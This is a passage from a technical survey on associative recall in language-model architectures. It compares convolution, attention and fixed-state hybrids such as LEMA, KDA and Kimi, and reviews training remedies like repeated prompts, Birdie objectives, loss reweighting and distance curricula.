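One reason is that the repeated-token rule is much broader than the definition of an AR hit. It turns attention on after any repeated token, including "the" and "of". Lindqvist and Orvieto found that over 40% of tokens in the Pile complete a repeated pair. Every such pair begins with a repeated token, so the rule probably turned attention on at close to half of all positions or more. Some of the gains on other tokens may therefore come from recall that the AR-hit rule doesn't count, such as completing common pairs or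 using loosely related earlier text.

At 360 million parameters, the full-attention hybrid had almost the same perplexity as the Transformer on AR hits (1.95 against 1.98), but its overall perplexity was 0.85 points lower. The difference on AR hits accounts for only about 0.001 nats of the hybrid's 0.094-nat lead. The rest comes from other tokens, where the Transformer already has every advantage that lookup can give.

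The published perplexity of 8.91 on other tokens is probably too low. If about 7% of tokens are AR hits, as the other rows imply, an overall perplexity of 8.59 corresponds to about 9.6 on other tokens, which would still be about one point better than the Transformer.

Convolution and attention may therefore complement each other. Cooper and colleagues' theorem about hybrids gives one possible reason, since a recurrent layer can efficiently collect information that an attention layer then uses in a lookup. In Li and Merrill's comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the hybrid's lead over a Transformer was largest on tokens that could not be copied from earlier text, which is also consistent with this idea.

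These experiments support a limited version of the causal claim. Better lookup removed most of BaseConv's deficit on AR hits, so the convolution layers caused that deficit. But AR hits account for only about half of BaseConv's total gap at 360 million parameters, so improvement on AR hits alone could not have closed 94% of that gap. The rest of the improvement came from attention's effect on other tokens, and the experiments can't separate recall that the AR-hit measure misses from other uses of attention.

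### Attention reduced to exact lookup

The opposite experiment removes averaging over tokens and partial matches from attention, leaving only exact lookup. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) introduced LEMA, in which every query and key is a list of 64 numbers, each +1 or −1. A query retrieves the value of the most recent earlier key that matches it in all 64 places, or zeros if there is no match.

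When LEMA generates text, each head can keep its keys and values in an ordinary dictionary. The head performs one lookup and one insertion per token, and a new value replaces the old one under the same key. After the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 A 7, a query for A returns only 7. In Brösamle's tests with conflicting pairs, LEMA predicted the latest value, while softmax attention and Gated DeltaNet divided their predictions among the alternatives.

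LEMA's keys are learned codes, so two different words can have the same code. LEMA could therefore recall by meaning, but only if the two codes match in every position.

Exact matching is hard to train because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change any match, so training gets no signal for how to adjust them. Brösamle began with stick-breaking attention, a smooth form of attention in which a strong match with a recent token reduces the attention given to earlier ones, and gradually sharpened it during training until only exact matches counted.

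Two-layer LEMA models with a width of 64, trained on a version of MQAR with only 8 pairs per sequence, recalled almost perfectly with 4,096 pairs. Gated DeltaNet models of the same width did worse once the number of pairs exceeded what their fixed memory could hold, even though they had trained on progressively longer sequences. The attention weights show that LEMA learned the two-layer method of induction heads.

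Brösamle then trained language models with 29 to 834 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. From 77 million parameters upward, LEMA models had the same loss as softmax Transformers with 55% to 57% as many parameters, so the largest LEMA model roughly matched a Transformer with 460 to 475 million.

To measure recall, Brösamle used a stricter version of the AR-hit rule, which counted only pairs that occurred at most 100 times per 10 billion training tokens. Each model's baseline was its loss when random tokens replaced the earlier occurrence of the pair. The difference between this baseline and the model's normal loss is the benefit of having seen the pair before. At the greatest distances, this benefit was 2.1 nats for LEMA and 0.7 for Gated DeltaNet. At short distances, LEMA had a higher loss than Gated DeltaNet, and softmax attention was better than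 LEMA at every distance.

The ranking was similar on a test of retrieving a seven-digit number from repeated filler text. The softmax Transformer was nearly perfect up to 16,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet failed on long texts although it had to remember only one number. LEMA's dictionaries stop changing after a few repetitions of the filler, so once LEMA can retrieve the number, more filler makes no difference. On harder retrieval tests, LEMA and Gated DeltaNet rarely gave the correct answer.

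LEMA recalls distant pairs better than Gated DeltaNet and can store far more of them, but it needs nearly twice the parameters of a softmax Transformer to reach the same loss. This suggests that exact lookup is only part of what makes attention useful, although the training method may also contribute to the gap. About 10% of the heads in the largest model never found a match. Training the 77-million-parameter model on five times as much text lowered its average loss but worsened its recall of rare pairs at every distance.

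Brösamle also trained a model of the same size with stick-breaking attention and ordinary, continuous keys. Its loss was slightly lower than that of softmax attention, and its recall of rare pairs was comparable. Favouring the latest match therefore does not reduce quality. The drop in quality comes from requiring an exact match between binary codes, or from the difficulty of training a model to produce one.

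Exact lookup also has practical advantages. LEMA's dictionaries can be stored in main memory instead of the scarcer memory of the graphics processor, and in Brösamle's tests generation speed stayed constant and close to that of Gated DeltaNet until the dictionary was nearly full. In the 834-million-parameter model, each head held about 1,700 entries on average after 16,000 tokens and 18,000 after 256,000. That is about one entry for every 10 to 14 tokens, because many tokens reused an existing key. Training still takes a lot of computation, since the smooth version compares every token with all the earlier ones.

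### Hybrids in large open models

Developers of large models have mostly chosen hybrids of attention and fixed-state layers. Brösamle attributes the use of attention layers to the poor recall that pure fixed-state models show in practice, even when their loss is competitive. Developers limit the number of attention layers to save memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the model of that name, gives this reason for using three layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) for every layer of full attention.

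The closest counterpart to the H3 experiment at a larger scale is in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compared a hybrid of KDA and attention with an attention-only model trained with the same recipe. The hybrid, built by Moonshot, has 48 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Both models used multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that stores keys and values in compressed form. The hybrid did better on every task evaluated, including those with long inputs. It also needed up to 75% less memory for keys and values, and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens.

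This result shows that a large model can give up most of its softmax layers without losing quality, but not how well KDA would do alone. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's smaller models, which had no softmax layers, KDA matched softmax attention in average loss but fell well behind on distant exact matches. The few attention layers in a hybrid may be enough to supply that ability, as they were in BaseConv.

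The type of fixed-state layer still matters in a hybrid. When the AliceAI developers replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, loss fell by about 0.02. Scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics, by 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark, and by 2 to 4 on educational tasks and information extraction. Information extraction depends most directly on recall, but it did not improve more than the others. The better memory update therefore helped with more than recall, at least when attention layers were present to do the lookups.

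Moonshot has since scaled this design up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3, whose weights became public in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of multi-head latent attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, lists the latent attention layers as every fourth layer up to the 92nd, plus the 93rd and last, so each one except the last follows three KDA layers. This arrangement would allow the division of labour that *Who Asks, Who Answers* found in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, where recurrent layers build the query and a softmax layer uses it to find the pair.

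Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, keeps all 69 KDA layers, but its other 24 layers no longer attend to the whole text. According to Raschka, a learned component selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. That is at most about 0.2% of a million-token context. Positions that one query skips remain available to the next, so these layers do not discard old text as a fixed-state layer might.

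The learned selection in *Zoology* instead chose which positions could perform a lookup, and each of those could search the whole text. In K3.1 Pro, every position can perform a lookup, but only among the chosen candidates. Both designs rely on most of the comparisons in full attention being unnecessary. K3.1 Pro's layer also can't retrieve a pair that its selector has left out.

Hybrids of this kind can compete with the best closed models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% according to Moonshot's Kimi site, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 55.95%. That improvement is not evidence for sparse attention, because Moonshot also gave K3.1 Pro much more training after the initial pretraining.

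## Changes to the training: teaching recall without changing the architecture

Adding attention layers improves a model's recall but leaves open whether the fixed-state layers could have recalled better by themselves. Researchers can test this by changing only the training. If the model then recalls well with the same memory, its architecture did not prevent recall. Lindqvist and Orvieto had already trained single layers of linear attention solely to retrieve pairs, and the layers retrieved thousands. A complete language model is a harder test because it must also predict ordinary text.

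### Can a trained language model copy?

Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their pretrained DeltaNet and softmax models a passage of text twice in a row and measured how many tokens of the repeat each model predicted correctly. At every step the model received the correct previous tokens, so it could guess many of the next ones without recalling the first copy. DeltaNet got about 50% right even when the first copy was left out.

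With a passage of 2,048 tokens, softmax attention scored 95.4% and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, so having read the passage once barely helped it. Softmax attention scored only 33% at that length, but the passage and its repeat together were twice as long as any text it had trained on.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained both models directly on copying. DeltaNet reached 99.8% accuracy at 4,096 tokens, and softmax attention copied perfectly at every length up to 4,096. On passages longer than those in training, softmax attention fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet declined gradually to 62% at 16,384. More training on long passages raised DeltaNet's accuracy at 16,384 tokens to 98%, or about 16,000 correct tokens, more than four times what a single DeltaNet layer retrieved from random text. Ordinary text is easier to copy than random tokens, but the result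 fits the idea that the capacities of the 20 layers add up.

Ordinary training had therefore left some of the memory's capacity for recall unused. But copy training made DeltaNet a much worse language model, reducing its accuracy on passages it had not already seen in the context from 49.4% to 22.4%. A useful remedy has to teach recall without damaging the model's other abilities.

### Reading the prompt twice

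Two papers from 2024 had already looked for remedies outside the architecture. One first considered the order of the text. If a long article about Galileo comes before the question of when he moved to Florence, a model must store every fact that might matter, but if the question comes first, it needs to store only the date.

In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) studied this with a task in which a model reads a set A, then a set B, and must name the element they share. The model has to remember A while it reads B. In tests, left-to-right models did better when A was the smaller set, especially if they had little memory. The paper also proves that if the input appears twice, a suitable recurrent model needs memory only in proportion to the smaller set, whichever set comes first. The proof does not extend to gated convolutions, which still need memory in proportion to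 the whole input.

Their practical method is to write the document and question twice in the prompt. The model has then already processed the question when it reaches the second copy of the document, so it can pick out the relevant information. They reported an average gain of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models on the six extraction and question-answering benchmarks, but that average appears to include two Transformers. Their table lists 14 recurrent models, which gained 11.3 points on average, and two Transformers, which gained 8.6 and 10.0. Repetition therefore helped both kinds of model and narrowed the gap between them only slightly.

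Knowing the question in advance explains only part of why repeating the prompt helps. According to Arora's blog post *Just read twice*, repeating the full prompt seemed to help more than repeating only the question. The phone-book experiment by Yarden and colleagues supports this, since large Mamba-2 models often failed to store the right number even when the name came first. Order still matters in simple settings. Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrievit* that Mamba-2 retrieved short token sequences from longer texts much better when the query came before the text.

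The *Just read twice* paper also proposed a new model, JRT-RNN, which reads the first 1,024 tokens in both directions. A model that sees upcoming tokens can't learn by predicting them, so Arora and colleagues hid about 15% of the tokens in this region and trained the model to restore them. The loss combines that task with ordinary next-token prediction on the rest of the text:

L = (w₁ L_next + w₂ L_hidden) / (w₁ + w₂)

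Here w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part. With 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, JRT-RNN averaged 49.5% on the recall benchmarks. The Transformer scored 51.4%, Based (which JRT-RNN extends) 42.6% and Mamba 36.8%.

This comparison favors JRT-RNN. On 512-token documents, it filled the rest of its 1,024-token region with a second copy of the document, while the other models read the document once. With blank padding instead, its score on the FDA extraction benchmark fell from 86.7% to 75.8%. On 2,000-token documents, which don't fit in the region, it scored 55.2% on FDA, compared with 79.7% for the Transformer. JRT-RNN also has separate key and value weights for the part it reads in both directions, so it changes the architecture as well as the training.

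### Training objectives for retrieval

Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *Birdie* that next-token prediction does little to teach fixed-state models retrieval. A model can predict most tokens from the few before them, and developers usually remove duplicated text from training data, which leaves fewer examples of copying to learn from. Transformers learn long-range retrieval anyway, but Blouir and colleagues suggested that recurrent models need a stronger training signal.

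The training mixed next-token prediction with tasks such as reproducing a whole passage, restoring shuffled text and filling in missing spans. In selective copying, the model receives the words on either side of a span and must return the span. For the sentence "Birds sing in the morning", given "Birds" and "the", it should answer "sing in". A small separate network predicted which tasks would help most at each stage and adjusted the mixture. Half the layers also read the prompt in both directions.

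The models, which included a recurrent design called Hawk, had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 32 billion tokens. The table gives the share of answers on the SQuAD question-answering benchmark that contained the correct text.

| Model | Next-token prediction | Birdie, left to right only | Birdie, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 16.6% | 27.2% | 55.8% |
| Transformer | 63.6% | – | 76.1% |

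On this benchmark, the new tasks alone raised Hawk's score by about 11 points, and reading the prompt in both directions added nearly 29 more.

The phone-book test gives better evidence that the training tasks help. Each book had 750 to 800 entries, and the model had to return between 1 and 32 numbers. All the models first trained for 1,000 steps on similar books. After ordinary pretraining, Hawk performed poorly even at finding one number, but a version that had trained on the new tasks and read only left to right did far better. The model trained with the full method found a single number in all 1,024 test books, although its accuracy fell as it had to return more numbers at once.

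Hawk's average score on 21 general benchmarks hardly changed, at 38.3% with Birdie and 39.1% without it. But the method was fragile. Training a simpler recurrent model on a fixed mixture of the same tasks did not teach it phone-book retrieval, and attempts to add the tasks in a second stage of pretraining failed.

### Repeating sentences and reweighting the loss

Lindqvist and Orvieto's 2026 remedies keep next-token prediction and left-to-right reading, so the model runs exactly as before once training ends. Because AR hits are rare in ordinary text, they aimed to increase recall's influence on training.

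Sentence repetition copies passages that average 64 tokens and inserts them at later sentence boundaries in the same context. When copied passages make up about 10% of the text, AR hits rise from 1.7% to 2.86% of tokens. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that repetition also makes associative recall appear earlier in the training of attention models.

Loss reweighting leaves the text alone and gives more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict. It works in four steps:

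1. The model reads the full sequence and gives each correct token a probability p_full.
2. It reads the sequence again in windows of 512 tokens, with its memory reset at each boundary, which gives p_short. This pass only measures and does not change the weights.
3. Each token receives a weight w = p_full / p_short, capped at 5, if that ratio is above e (about 2.7) and the token is at least 128 tokens into its window. All other tokens receive a weight of 1.
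4. The training loss is the weighted average −Σ w ln p_full / Σ w.

If distant context raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the token gets a weight of 3 instead of the usual 1. A rise from 0.1 to 0.6 would give a weight of 6, which the cap reduces to 5. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is below the threshold, so the token gets no extra weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the average weight at 1, so ordinary tokens count slightly less than before.

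An existing method, LongCE, weights almost every token by this ratio, and it raised the loss on held-out text by 0.087 nats. The version with a threshold raised it by only 0.033 nats and kept nearly all the gain in recall. A weakness of both versions is that they give no extra weight to a distant clue if the model hasn't yet learned to use it.

Lindqvist and Orvieto applied the remedies in the last 20% of training, without adding tokens or steps. They also trained one KDA model with both remedies from the start. In the table, perplexity is the mean over the LAMBADA and WikiText datasets, and the softmax averages are calculated from the scores on each benchmark.

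| Model and training | Extraction | Question answering | All six, exact prefix | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 43.6% | 27.8 |
| KDA, repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 58.7% | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighting | 29.5% | 35.2% | 51.7% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 66.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both from the start | 48.9% | 36.2% | – | 29.6 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 68.3% | 30.7 |
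| Softmax, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 81.5% | 32.8 |

Together, the two remedies raised extraction by 18.5 points and question answering by 5.2 on average across the four fixed-state designs, but they also raised perplexity by 2.0 points. KDA's loss on held-out web text rose by 0.054 nats, which is more than the gap between any of the fixed-state models and softmax attention after standard training. The remedies are therefore worthwhile only if retrieval from long texts matters more than average loss, as it often does in practice.

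In smaller KDA models with about 62 million parameters, sentence repetition throughout training raised exact-prefix accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 8.0 points when repetition was limited to the last 10% of training. Both versions added 0.029 nats to the loss. Since repetition throughout training replaced far more fresh text, the increase in loss probably comes from the change in training priorities rather than the lost text.

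Multiplying the weight of every AR hit by five worked less well. It sharply reduced the loss on AR hits, but extraction reached only 23.6% and question answering 31.8%. A model can therefore improve on AR hits without gaining much on the tasks they are meant to explain.

### How much of the gap closes?

The remedies had their largest effect on AR hits 512 or more tokens back, where fixed-state models had been weakest. The table gives each design's extra loss, in nats, on those tokens. A negative number means the fixed-state model did better than the softmax model in that comparison.

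| Design | Both standard | Remedies for the fixed-state model only | Remedies for both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | +0.46 | −0.04 | +0.32 |
| GLA | +0.56 | −0.03 | +0.34 |
| Gated DeltaNet | +0.39 | −0.09 | +0.28 |
| KDA | +0.33 | −0.15 | +0.22 |

With these remedies, all four designs overtook a softmax model that had standard training. But the remedies also improved softmax attention, by 0.37 nats, so the gap shrank by only 30% to 40% when both kinds of model had them. A gap also remained on extraction, where the four designs rose from an average of 15.7% to 34.2% and softmax attention rose from 52.1% to 65.4%, which cut the difference from about 36 points to 31.

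The new skill was also unreliable. Lindqvist and Orvieto hid numbers and words in long texts and asked models to retrieve them. With both remedies applied from the start of training, KDA's average accuracy on these tests rose from 37.2% to 54.4% with the standard prompt and from 53.1% to 83.8% with an exact prefix. But on the test of finding a number in natural text, this model scored 99% at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. Sentence repetition alone lowered the scores of three designs on that test at 4,000 tokens, with Gated DeltaNet falling from 48% to 21%. Accuracy was much steadier when the model received the correct earlier tokens of each answer, which means many failures came from a single wrong token in an answer it could mostly retrieve.

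Each setting had only one training run, and the models are small, so minor differences between designs may be noise.

### Teaching recall one distance at a time

Boesch and Wee found a task on which a model could fail completely or succeed depending on the training signal. The input was four key-value pairs, then distractors, then one key to look up. Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution could store 32 pairs almost perfectly, yet on this task it stayed at chance (about 2%) even in sequences of 64 tokens. Simplified Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 models failed in the same way, while a two-layer attention model was always right.

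Lack of capacity can't explain a failure on four pairs. Forgetting over distance is also unlikely, because accuracy was just as low at 64 tokens as at 256. Boesch and Wee argue that the model fails because it must learn to store the pairs and ignore the distractors from feedback on only one token at the end. Until it learns to ignore the distractors, they overwrite the pairs, and the feedback contains almost no information about what went wrong.

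A curriculum fixed this. Each training batch used a randomly chosen distance between the pairs and the query, from zero up to the maximum, and testing was always at the maximum. At zero distance, nothing overwrites the pairs, so the model can learn to look up a key and then extend the skill to longer distances. Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 100% with the same architecture.

That was the best case. Over ten random seeds, 7 runs with the curriculum passed 80% accuracy, compared with 1 of 10 when the model had more queries per sequence but no curriculum. These models read in both directions, and a left-to-right version succeeded in 5 of 10 runs. An attention model with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking token positions, succeeded in 6 of 10 under the same curriculum, so the unreliability is not specific to fixed-state models.

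The random-distance curriculum failed in all 9 runs at 256 tokens. Raising the maximum distance gradually worked in 4 of 5 runs at that length but in none of 6 at 512. Boesch and Wee then raised the distance only while the model's accuracy stayed above 60%, and all 6 runs succeeded. The earlier schedule had increased the distance before the model had learned to recall over shorter ones.

All these tests used tiny models and artificial sequences. Boesch and Wee also summarise a companion study of language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which they converted from attention models. The accuracy-based schedule worked in all 3 runs at the smaller size and in 2 of 3 at the larger. But every successful model's accuracy fell to chance on tokens left out of the recall training. Associative recall should work for any key and value, so these models had learned something narrower.

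### A missing signal or a built-in bias?

These results may mean that any of these architectures can learn recall if training rewards it enough. They may instead mean that fixed-state designs have a built-in bias against precise retrieval, which extra training can overcome, though with some tradeoff.

Birdie, the copying test and the distance curriculum all suggest that the training signal is important, since recall improved greatly while the memory stayed the same size. Learning-rate tuning had a similar effect on Mamba. But a weak signal can't be the full explanation, because models with softmax attention were trained on the same text, with the same few AR hits, and learned to copy without help.

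Pantazopoulos and colleagues measured this bias more directly. They trained models with about 150 million parameters to find a pair of tokens in a string and reproduce the three tokens after it. Every example rewarded retrieval, so the training signal was as strong as possible. Even so, the SSMs needed roughly ten times as much data as the best hybrids to reach 95% accuracy, and Transformers with rotary encoding fell in between. Larger memories helped the SSMs, but they still did worse than the Transformer. The bias isn't exclusive to recurrent designs, since Transformers without position encoding needed as much data as the SSMs.

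Memory size may also limit recall in language models. *StateX* (2025) enlarged the memory of pretrained GLA and Mamba-2 models with 1.3 billion parameters, then trained them on another 10 billion tokens. The enlarged models recalled better than models given the same extra training with their original memory. This is consistent with the unused capacity that Lindqvist and Orvieto found, because a larger memory also reduces interference between pairs and may make retrieval easier to learn.

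The evidence fits a combination of the two readings better than either one alone. The architecture determines how much practice a model needs, and ordinary text provides enough for softmax attention but too little for the fixed-state designs. Extra practice raises perplexity by about two points for both, and softmax attention stays ahead. It is still unclear how far more practice would close the gap, because Lindqvist and Orvieto used both remedies from the start of training only on KDA, not on a softmax model.
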